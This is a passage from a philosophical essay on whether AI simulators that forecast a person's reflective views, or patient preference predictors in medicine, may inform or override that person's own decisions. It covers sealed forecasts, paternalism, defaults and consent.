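The simplest safeguard is to seal the forecast until Ana has given her final answer. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, and sealing is meant to keep the forecast private. It must be hidden from the discussion leader, the trustee and whoever chooses the reading, as well as from Ana, since any of them could act on it.

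Even a sealed prediction may influence people. In Naito and Shirado's first three studies, the predictions stayed hidden until people had chosen, yet people behaved differently just because they believed a prediction existed. Researchers could check for this effect by including a comparison group whose views nobody predicts. Everyone could agree beforehand that their views might be predicted, without learning which group they were in.

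Researchers could also measure the effect of hearing a forecast without making up a false one. They could take people about whom two simulators disagree and show each person one of the two forecasts, chosen at random. Suppose 60% of those who see "yes" end up answering yes, compared with 40% of those who see "no". Because the forecasts were assigned at random, the forecast shown must have determined the answer for at least 20% of the people.

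Opposing arguments should help when a system also discusses the question with Ana. But a human opponent might not balance the system much, given how badly expert debaters did against AI. Limiting the length and speed of the system's replies might help, since this removed its advantage in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. A second model could argue the other side with the same freedom as the first, although Ana might then face more claims than she could check and defer to one of the models.

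Delaying disclosure has a drawback, because the forecast could help Ana, for instance by prompting her to look for an argument she had been avoiding. As a compromise, the researchers could record her view at the end of the month, then show her the forecast and the reasons for it, and let her think again before she gives a second answer. They would score the simulator against her first answer, and she could act on the second.

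### Predictions people make about themselves

No one can hide Ana's own forecast from her. Having said "no," she may find it harder to say yes later. She may also give less attention to the arguments for equal weight, or look for weaknesses in them to prove herself right. *Constructive Alignment* treats asking about a preference as part of what shapes it, so even asking Ana for a forecast could affect her view. The experiments by Strandberg and colleagues suggest that asking her to defend the forecast could affect her view more. People in those experiments became attached to answers they had never given, so Ana may well become attached to one she gave herself.

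This is harmless, and even useful, when Ana predicts that she will finish the reading. But if a prediction of her conclusion makes her less willing to change her mind, it interferes with her reflection.

Comparing people's own forecasts with those of a sealed simulator is also unfair, because people's forecasts can help make themselves come true, while the simulator's can't influence anyone. The group that skips the self-prediction shows how large this advantage is. Suppose most of the self-predictions are "no," and 45% of the people who made a prediction end up accepting equal weight, compared with 55% of those who skipped it. If the groups were otherwise alike, making the prediction kept at least 10% of people from accepting equal weight. Some of the correct self-predictions would then be correct only because the researchers had asked for them.

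## What a more accurate prediction would entitle anyone to do

Suppose the sealed comparison shows that the simulator predicts people's views after a month of reflection better than they do themselves, and that this holds for people like Ana. She still says she would reject equal weight, and the simulator still gives an 80% chance that she would accept it. The trustee who manages her standing donation now has good reason to believe the simulator. Whether he may act on its prediction depends on why anyone should leave such decisions to Ana.

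### Freedom because people know best

One traditional reason not to interfere in people's decisions depends on accuracy. Mill says in *On Liberty* (1859), quoted in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. A simulator seems to remove much of this advantage, since it has Ana's whole interview and she has probably forgotten half of what she said. But it fills gaps with population data, which are general presumptions in Mill's sense, so his warning about misapplying them still holds for an atypical person.

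Mill also thought that if a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The official seems to be acting on a forecast of what the man would want if he knew more, and Mill allowed this only when the harm was certain. If crossing is merely dangerous, the man may have reasons for taking the risk that only he can weigh, so the official should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child or in no state to reflect. The trustee has an 80% forecast and plenty of time to talk to Ana, so by Mill's test he should tell her about the forecast and leave the money alone.

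The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, thinks AI could give people the benefit of better knowledge and still leave the choice to them. His "Choice Engines" would make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. Because consumers care about different things, the engines would tailor their help to each person and preserve a high degree of free choice. Sunstein wants legal safeguards, since self-interested actors could use the same systems to exploit or deceive people. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he warned that the engines might have biases too, including some that people don't have. In Ana's case, a Choice Engine might put charities for future generations at the top of her donation form and keep all the others available.

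*Brave New Nudge* replies to this proposal. If people should be free to choose only because they know what is best for them, their claim to freedom weakens as machines get better at identifying it. Cosmos Institute therefore turns to a different argument in Mill, who thought that people develop their judgement by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepts an engine's recommendation of a car may get a better car than she would have picked. But if she left all the comparing of options to the engine, she got no practice in judging them. After ten years of such advice, she might be free to reject a recommendation but lack the judgement to do it well.

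The essay cites a 2025 experiment in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This supports the general worry about practice, but the experiment was about schoolwork, and people who take advice about their values may not become worse at judging values. Cosmos Institute accepts that delegating a single choice has a trivial effect. So its argument gives Ana a good reason to do the month of reading herself, and a reason to be wary of a service that forecasts all her opinions, but it doesn't show why redirecting one donation would be wrong.

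Another of its objections does apply to a single use. A Choice Engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were adequately informed and unbiased, so somebody has to decide which of their habits count as biases. If Ana cares more about her grandchildren than about strangers in the far future, one designer might correct this as a bias while another might respect it as love. More accurate predictions don't solve this problem, which Carlsmith's altruist also faced with the novel.

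### Correct decisions that still wrong the person

Some philosophers think paternalism wrongs people even when the paternalist is right. In a 2000 essay on paternalism and contract law, Seana Shiffrin describes a paternalist as someone who substitutes their own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter that is legitimately the other person's to control, because they consider their own superior. The wrong lies in the disrespect for the other person's agency, so a good result doesn't remove it.

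Shiffrin's account, unlike the usual definition of paternalism, doesn't require the paternalist to be acting for the person's own good. If the trustee redirects Ana's donation, the beneficiaries will be people in the future, so he could deny being paternalistic under the usual definition. He can't deny it under Shiffrin's, provided the donation is Ana's to direct.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), ties paternalism to a negative judgement about someone's ability to advance her own interests or values, even if she has the relevant information. Acting on that judgement treats an adult as though she couldn't plan her own life. If the trustee tells Ana about an argument she has never read, he gives her information without implying anything about her abilities, but if he doesn't tell her because he expects her to weigh it badly, he is making the judgement that Quong objects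 to.

The trustee can't defend himself by saying that he thinks highly of Ana's judgement and is only following the one she would make after a month of thought. She hasn't made that judgement, so he would be following a simulator's estimate of it. He would also be deciding for her that her reflective view should govern the money instead of her present one, and that decision is hers too.

These accounts identify a reason against interfering but don't by themselves show how strong it is. Someone who thinks only people's welfare matters would see nothing wrong with a correct substitution, apart from resentment and other side effects. Most people would accept some paternalism to prevent a disaster, but a donation going to a hospital when it might have gone to another charity isn't one.

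Some evidence also suggests that people who intervene don't simply follow what they know about the other person. In the experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), participants acting as policymakers could let another person choose between a lottery and a safe amount of money, or impose one of the two. Policymakers intervened over 60% less often when that person had full knowledge of the lottery, so they seem to have treated ignorance as justifying intervention. When they learned which option the other person preferred, they gave that preference about as much weight as their own in deciding what to impose. They also leaned towards caution, imposing the safe option in 79.6% of cases when both they and the other person preferred it, but the lottery in only 52.2% when both preferred that.

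These were small gambles, and a trustee has legal duties that the policymakers lacked. Still, a trustee who cares about future generations might find an 80% forecast of "yes" more compelling than an 80% forecast of "no". An accurate simulator can't prevent this, but the trustee could guard against it by committing, before seeing any forecast, to treat both answers the same way.

### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

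The fullest practical debate about acting on predicted views concerns patients who can't express their own. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. In such cases, doctors and courts in many countries ask relatives for a *substituted judgement*, meaning the choice the patient would make if she could. According to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide at the time of key medical decisions.

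Relatives who make these decisions are called surrogates, and they often guess wrong. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged the patient's preference in about a third of hypothetical scenarios. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated. The difference may be due to easy cases, such as a curable infection, for which most people want antibiotics and surrogates can easily guess correctly.

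Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and religion. An algorithm would use correlations in the data to estimate what a particular patient would want. It might find, for example, that most young women with a background like S's would refuse continued tube feeding. Rid and Wendler believed such a predictor would be at least as accurate as surrogates for an average person. They suggested using its predictions as an aid to discussion, as a "weak default" that applies unless a surrogate objects, or as a "strong default" that gives way only to compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

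Critics objected that statistics about other people don't express this patient's values. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared the predictor to the bare statistical evidence in the example of the prisoners and the guard. In a strong version of the objection, Stephen John argued that a decision for S should rest only on reasons and evidence she would have considered herself. On this view, if S would never have decided about tube feeding by asking what other women of 26 want, nobody should decide for her that way.

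Earp and colleagues answer a related complaint, that an algorithm can't appreciate a patient's reasons, by pointing out that we don't demand this of relatives. A husband who remembers his wife saying she would refuse tube feeding can report it without understanding her reasons. This answer is good but limited, because the husband is passing on something his wife said. His example supports predictions based on a patient's own words, but it does little to support predictions based on a survey of strangers.

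In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany about preference prediction. One physician raised a different worry about such data: many healthy people can't imagine living with a severe disability, while people who have one often report a good quality of life. A predictor trained on healthy people could therefore accurately predict that a patient would have refused treatment if asked before her injury, but it wouldn't predict what she would have thought after learning how people in her condition live. Substituted judgement usually aims at the view the patient held when she could last decide, which can differ from her reflective view.

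### Making the prediction personal

In response to these criticisms, Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on material from the patient, such as her emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to decide for her.

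This last prediction addresses a further objection from Jakob Mainz, who points out that patients may care about how others work out their wishes. Some might hate the idea of doctors consulting their social media posts, and others might want their family to decide even if the family gets it wrong. But such wishes can depend on what people know about the accuracy of these methods. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% of patients continue to prioritise their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Patients should hear how accurate both the predictor and their relatives are likely to be before anyone relies on their consent to a predictor or their refusal of one.

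No one had built a P4 when the proposal appeared. Two years later, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cited a prototype by Georg Starke and others. It used somewhat different machine-learning methods from those proposed and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which is about as good as surrogates are typically estimated to be, or slightly better.

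The reply also suggests that an interview about medical values might allow "something like 85% accuracy", which would be much better than most surrogates. But that figure is the normalised accuracy from the original interview study by Park and colleagues. The predictions in that study matched about 68% of people's answers, which is close to how often surrogates are right. Because the questions were different, this doesn't show that an interview-based predictor would do no better than surrogates, but the 85% figure isn't evidence that it would.

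A predictor can be useful without being much better than a surrogate. Suppose there are two options, a surrogate is right two thirds of the time, a predictor is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 57% of cases, and when they agree they will be right 83% of the time. This could reassure a husband who dreads making the decision alone. When they disagree, however, the predictor will be right only 55% of the time. A predictor this accurate works well as an aid to discussion, but making its answer a strong default would often mean overruling the husband with accuracy only slightly better than chance. Agreement would be less reassuring if both tended to be wrong about the same unusual patients.

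### Whether a personal predictor is needed at all

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the proposal faces a dilemma. If the patient's messages show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them, and they will learn more from the originals because fine-tuning removes when she said something, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the messages don't show what she would want, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. Its answer then looks personal but relies on statistics about other people, as Rid and Wendler's predictor did.

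Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. Alice's church taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and for years she repeated this in messages to her family. More recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept giving her family the old view because she feared being judged. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce whichever view appears most often. Marchegiani would replace the model with a search system, the Patient Preference Retriever, which would find Alice's relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment.

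The dilemma leaves out evidence that is relevant but not explicit. Suppose Alice's messages contain five hints, none clear enough to quote as her answer. Each is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse life support as among people who would want it. If refusing and wanting it were equally likely at the start, and the hints are independent, the odds of refusal become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. A family reading the same messages one at a time could easily miss their combined weight.

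Marchegiani could reply that the weight of each hint comes from what other people want, so weighing them still relies on population statistics. It does, but so does her own system. In her sample output, the retriever lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life support, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she may have. Neither is about life support, so sorting them this way requires assumptions about what organ donors and religious people usually want. Since even Alice's own words need this kind of interpretation, evidence about her is less distinct from statistics about others than either side suggests.

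The retriever also leaves the final inference to surrogates, whose mistakes were the reason for building a predictor. Surrogates may do much better when they can read Alice's messages. Researchers could test this by asking healthy volunteers about their treatment wishes, then comparing how accurately three groups of relatives infer those wishes when one group is given the volunteer's messages, one a prediction, and one both.

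Marchegiani is more convincing when she says that families can't tell what a fluent answer is based on. Earp and colleagues imagined a predictor that supports its answer by citing an email from 1990, in which a patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. That email would be an excellent reason for the prediction if it exists, but language models sometimes invent sources, so the family needs to be able to open it. A predictor that also retrieved its sources would meet much of Marchegiani's criticism, though it would expose more of the private lives of patients and their correspondents than a prediction alone would. Ana's simulator is easier to check than a fine-tuned model because her interview is in its prompt. It can quote the passages it relies on, and anyone with the transcript can look them up.

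Other critics would rather put the effort into advance directives, in which people record their wishes while they still can. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigning have produced few directives, and that the evidence that they help is mixed. But they welcome a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style to combine prediction with directives. A predictor could draft a directive while the person is well, and she could correct and sign it, so the prediction would be only a first draft and she would make the decision herself.

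### What changes when the person can speak

S can't decide about the tube feeding, so a prediction about her doesn't replace any decision of hers. Somebody has to decide, and without a predictor her husband or parents will have to guess. Ana can decide for herself, so if the trustee follows the simulator against her word, he replaces her decision with a guess.

Funer and Hempeler rank a patient's own instructions above any prediction, partly because instructions are better evidence of what she wanted. This reason doesn't apply well to Ana, because we have supposed that the simulator predicts her reflective view better than she does.

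They also have a reason that does apply here. They follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who describe a competent patient's informed choice as "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". When Ana tells the trustee to keep supporting the local hospital, she isn't predicting anything, so the simulator can't show that she is mistaken unless she still wants the donation to follow her reflective view.

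The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes a similar objection to the P4, arguing that the attitudes people reveal in their messages aren't decisions and don't become decisions when a model predicts from them. Marchegiani admits that this may count against her retriever too, although some messages seem to her to be genuine acts of self-determination, such as a long exchange in which someone resolves to become an organ donor. Most of what Ana said in her two-hour interview wasn't an act of self-determination, because she was answering a researcher's questions and didn't know that a trustee might one day treat her answers as instructions.

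Earp and colleagues want the P4 to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. If a morbid fear of needles kept a patient from accepting intravenous medicine while she had capacity, they don't think her doctors should withhold the medicine for that reason once she has lost capacity. But while she could still decide for herself, her doctors had to respect her refusal, however well they understood her deeper values.

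Many patients fall in between. Someone with delirium may be able to decide again in a few days, so her doctors should ask her then if the decision can wait. If it can't, they have a reason to choose whatever leaves her the most options. Ana doesn't have a reflective view yet because she hasn't done the reading, so the trustee can offer to pay for the books.

### How far a use displaces the person

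A forecast can be used in milder ways than acting on it against Ana's word. The uses below are ordered by how much they displace her, from least to most.

| Use | In Ana's case | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a question | The simulator asks about a tension between two of her answers | She replies and moves on |
| Showing the forecast with its evidence | She sees the 80% and the passages behind it | She can reject it, though it may already have influenced her |
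| Setting a default | Her money goes to a charity for future generations unless she objects | It keeps going there until she notices |
| Acting in her absence | The trustee decides while nobody can reach her | She finds out afterwards |
| Overriding a stated view | The trustee moves the money after she has told him not to | She has to replace him or take him to court |

Raising a question requires very little accuracy. If only three in ten of the simulator's questions lead Ana to think about something worthwhile, the other seven take up a few minutes of her time. She does have to agree to have her data analyzed. In iSAGE, a design by Giubilini and colleagues, users choose which texts the system learns from. Their example is Alex, who values family and loyalty but has taken a job with long hours. The system detects from her calendar and email that she visits her parents less and less often,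 and alerts her. Alex can decide that her priorities have changed, that they haven't and she should book a visit, or that the system is wrong about her.

Neither Shiffrin nor Quong gives her much reason to complain, because nobody has replaced her judgement. The Cosmos Institute's worry about lost practice hardly applies either, since Alex has to do the thinking. Giubilini and colleagues do see a risk that an environmentalist may get discouraged and give up his ideals if the system keeps showing him how far he falls short of them. A system could also steer people by asking awkward questions about only one side of an issue.

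The simulator has to meet a higher standard if Ana will see its forecast, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than she is. A less accurate forecast can still help her if she knows how reliable it is, just as the group mean improved her own estimate in the earlier example. The simulator does have to be well calibrated, and its record should come from predicting changes of mind, not present answers. iSAGE would tell the user what the kind of person who has made choices like theirs would probably value and do. This wording helps because it prompts Ana to consider whether she is that kind of person. She should also be able to choose whether to see the forecast and, because it might steer her, whether to record her own view first.

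Lang describes in more detail how such a conversation should go and calls it *co-reasoning*. The system and the user owe each other reasons. If the system doubts what Ana says about herself, it has to explain why. The explanation has to reflect how it actually reached its conclusion, which is still hard to guarantee with language models. If Ana says that her values have changed, she has to explain why the system should believe her, but she doesn't have to defend the new values.

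Lang's test case, borrowed from Giubilini and Savulescu, is a utilitarian who receives very demanding advice and then says he no longer believes in utilitarianism. He may have changed his mind, he may never have been much of a utilitarian, or he may be looking for an excuse. The system would ask what he felt when he read the advice, why the theory now seems wrong, and whether he has ever met a demand that seemed excessive at first. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change would need more support than a small one. The system can decline to update its model of him until he gives it a reason to, but it can't veto his decision.

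That refusal is a mild form of pressure. Suppose Ana finishes her month, accepts equal weight because of an argument she finds hard to put into words, and then has to justify the change before the system stops advising her according to her old values. An articulate person would get her new values recognised sooner than an inarticulate one, though her change of mind might be no more genuine. It would be fairer for the system to record Ana's new view immediately, flag any doubt about it, and give her advice based on both the old view and the new one until the doubt is settled.

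The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects to personalised advisers in general because they try to predict what a person has to decide. Lang replies that this objection applies only to systems that dictate an answer. Lang seems right about an adviser that presents its forecast as a starting point for discussion. But Ana might still defer to the 80%, as people deferred to the adviser in the experiments by Landes and colleagues.

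Once the simulator's prediction sets a default, it affects what happens even if Ana does nothing. Suppose a default matches what 70 of every 100 people would choose on reflection, and 80% of the remaining 30 never look at it. Then 24 people get something they would have rejected. Raising the default's accuracy to 85% would reduce that number to 12. Keeping the accuracy at 70% but asking everyone to confirm, so that only 20% of the 30 overlook the default, would reduce it to 6. Getting people to notice a default can therefore matter more than making it more accurate.

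A right to opt out protects the choice people would make if they looked at the default, which may not match their reflective view. Ana would opt out of a default that sent her money to future generations, and if the simulator is right, she would be rejecting what she would have wanted after a month of thought. Sunstein's commitment to freedom of choice means accepting this. Cosmos Institute's objection is stronger against defaults than against the milder uses, because a default takes effect when people don't stop to think.

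A default needs less consent when there has to be one. If a donation form must list some charity first, a forecast of what Ana would want may be as good a basis for the order as the alphabet, provided that she can see how the order was chosen. But Ana has already told the trustee where her money should go. A default based on the forecast would replace her instruction, so the trustee should introduce one only if she asks for it. In hospitals, a weak default can easily turn into a strong one. In the survey by Benzinger and colleagues, 55 of the 400 physicians mentioned the danger that doctors, especially inexperienced ones, would rely too much on the prediction. Earp and colleagues see a similar danger in the confident tone of language models, and suggest that a predictor should state its uncertainty.

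Acting in Ana's absence is justified only if somebody has to act. Suppose she is at sea and out of contact, and a donor will double any gift to one of two charities if it arrives by midnight. Her standing instruction mentions neither. The trustee could reasonably use the simulator if it predicts her choices on such questions better than he or her sister can. He should first look for anything she has said about the two charities, and afterwards tell her what he did and why. If she had left a clear instruction, he should follow it even if the simulator predicted that she would regret it.

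Ideally, a patient would have authorised the simulator in advance. For patients who haven't, Earp and colleagues list four options: ask the relatives for consent, use only public information, go ahead anyway, or don't use the predictor. They take no position on which is best. Ana's trustee can safely leave the predictor out, because the worst outcome is a missed chance to double a gift. S's doctors have no neutral choice, because her life depends on whether they continue or stop treatment. Leaving out the predictor only means they decide with less information.

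The accuracy needed also depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that wrongly stopping treatment is *k* times as bad as wrongly continuing it, and let *p* be the probability that the patient would want to stop. Stopping has the lower expected cost only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If wrongly stopping treatment and wrongly continuing it are equally bad, any probability above 50% that stopping is right is enough to justify it. If wrongly stopping is four times as bad, that probability, *p*, has to exceed 80%, and if it is nine times as bad, 90%. The 55% chance that a predictor is right when it disagrees with a surrogate would rarely be enough. The predictor's accuracy can't determine *k*, which is how many times as bad wrongly stopping is. Some patients fear years of unwanted treatment more than an early death, so *k* should come from the patient's own values as far as anyone can discover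 them.

Overriding what Ana has said is different, because a more accurate prediction doesn't give anyone permission to do it. Mill's official may only warn a competent adult about a risk, and Sunstein's engines leave people free to choose otherwise. On Shiffrin's and Quong's accounts, Ana would have a complaint even if the simulator were never wrong. Some of the German physicians similarly wrote that patients are entitled to make irrational decisions. The trustee may refuse to carry out an instruction that would wrong somebody else, but he would then be relying on that person's claims and wouldn't need a prediction of Ana's views.

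Her own consent could change this. She might tell the trustee today to follow the simulator for the next year and ignore any objection she makes, because she knows she tends to back out of commitments. People bind themselves similarly when they put money in an irrevocable trust. Lang compares handing oneself over to a dictatorial adviser to selling oneself into slavery, which Mill thought no one could do in the name of freedom, but she would be giving up control of only one donation for one year. If she understood what she was agreeing to, the trustee could keep to the arrangement when she complains in March. He would be entitled to do so because she had decided it, just as he would be if she had told him to follow her sister's advice, however poor her sister's record.
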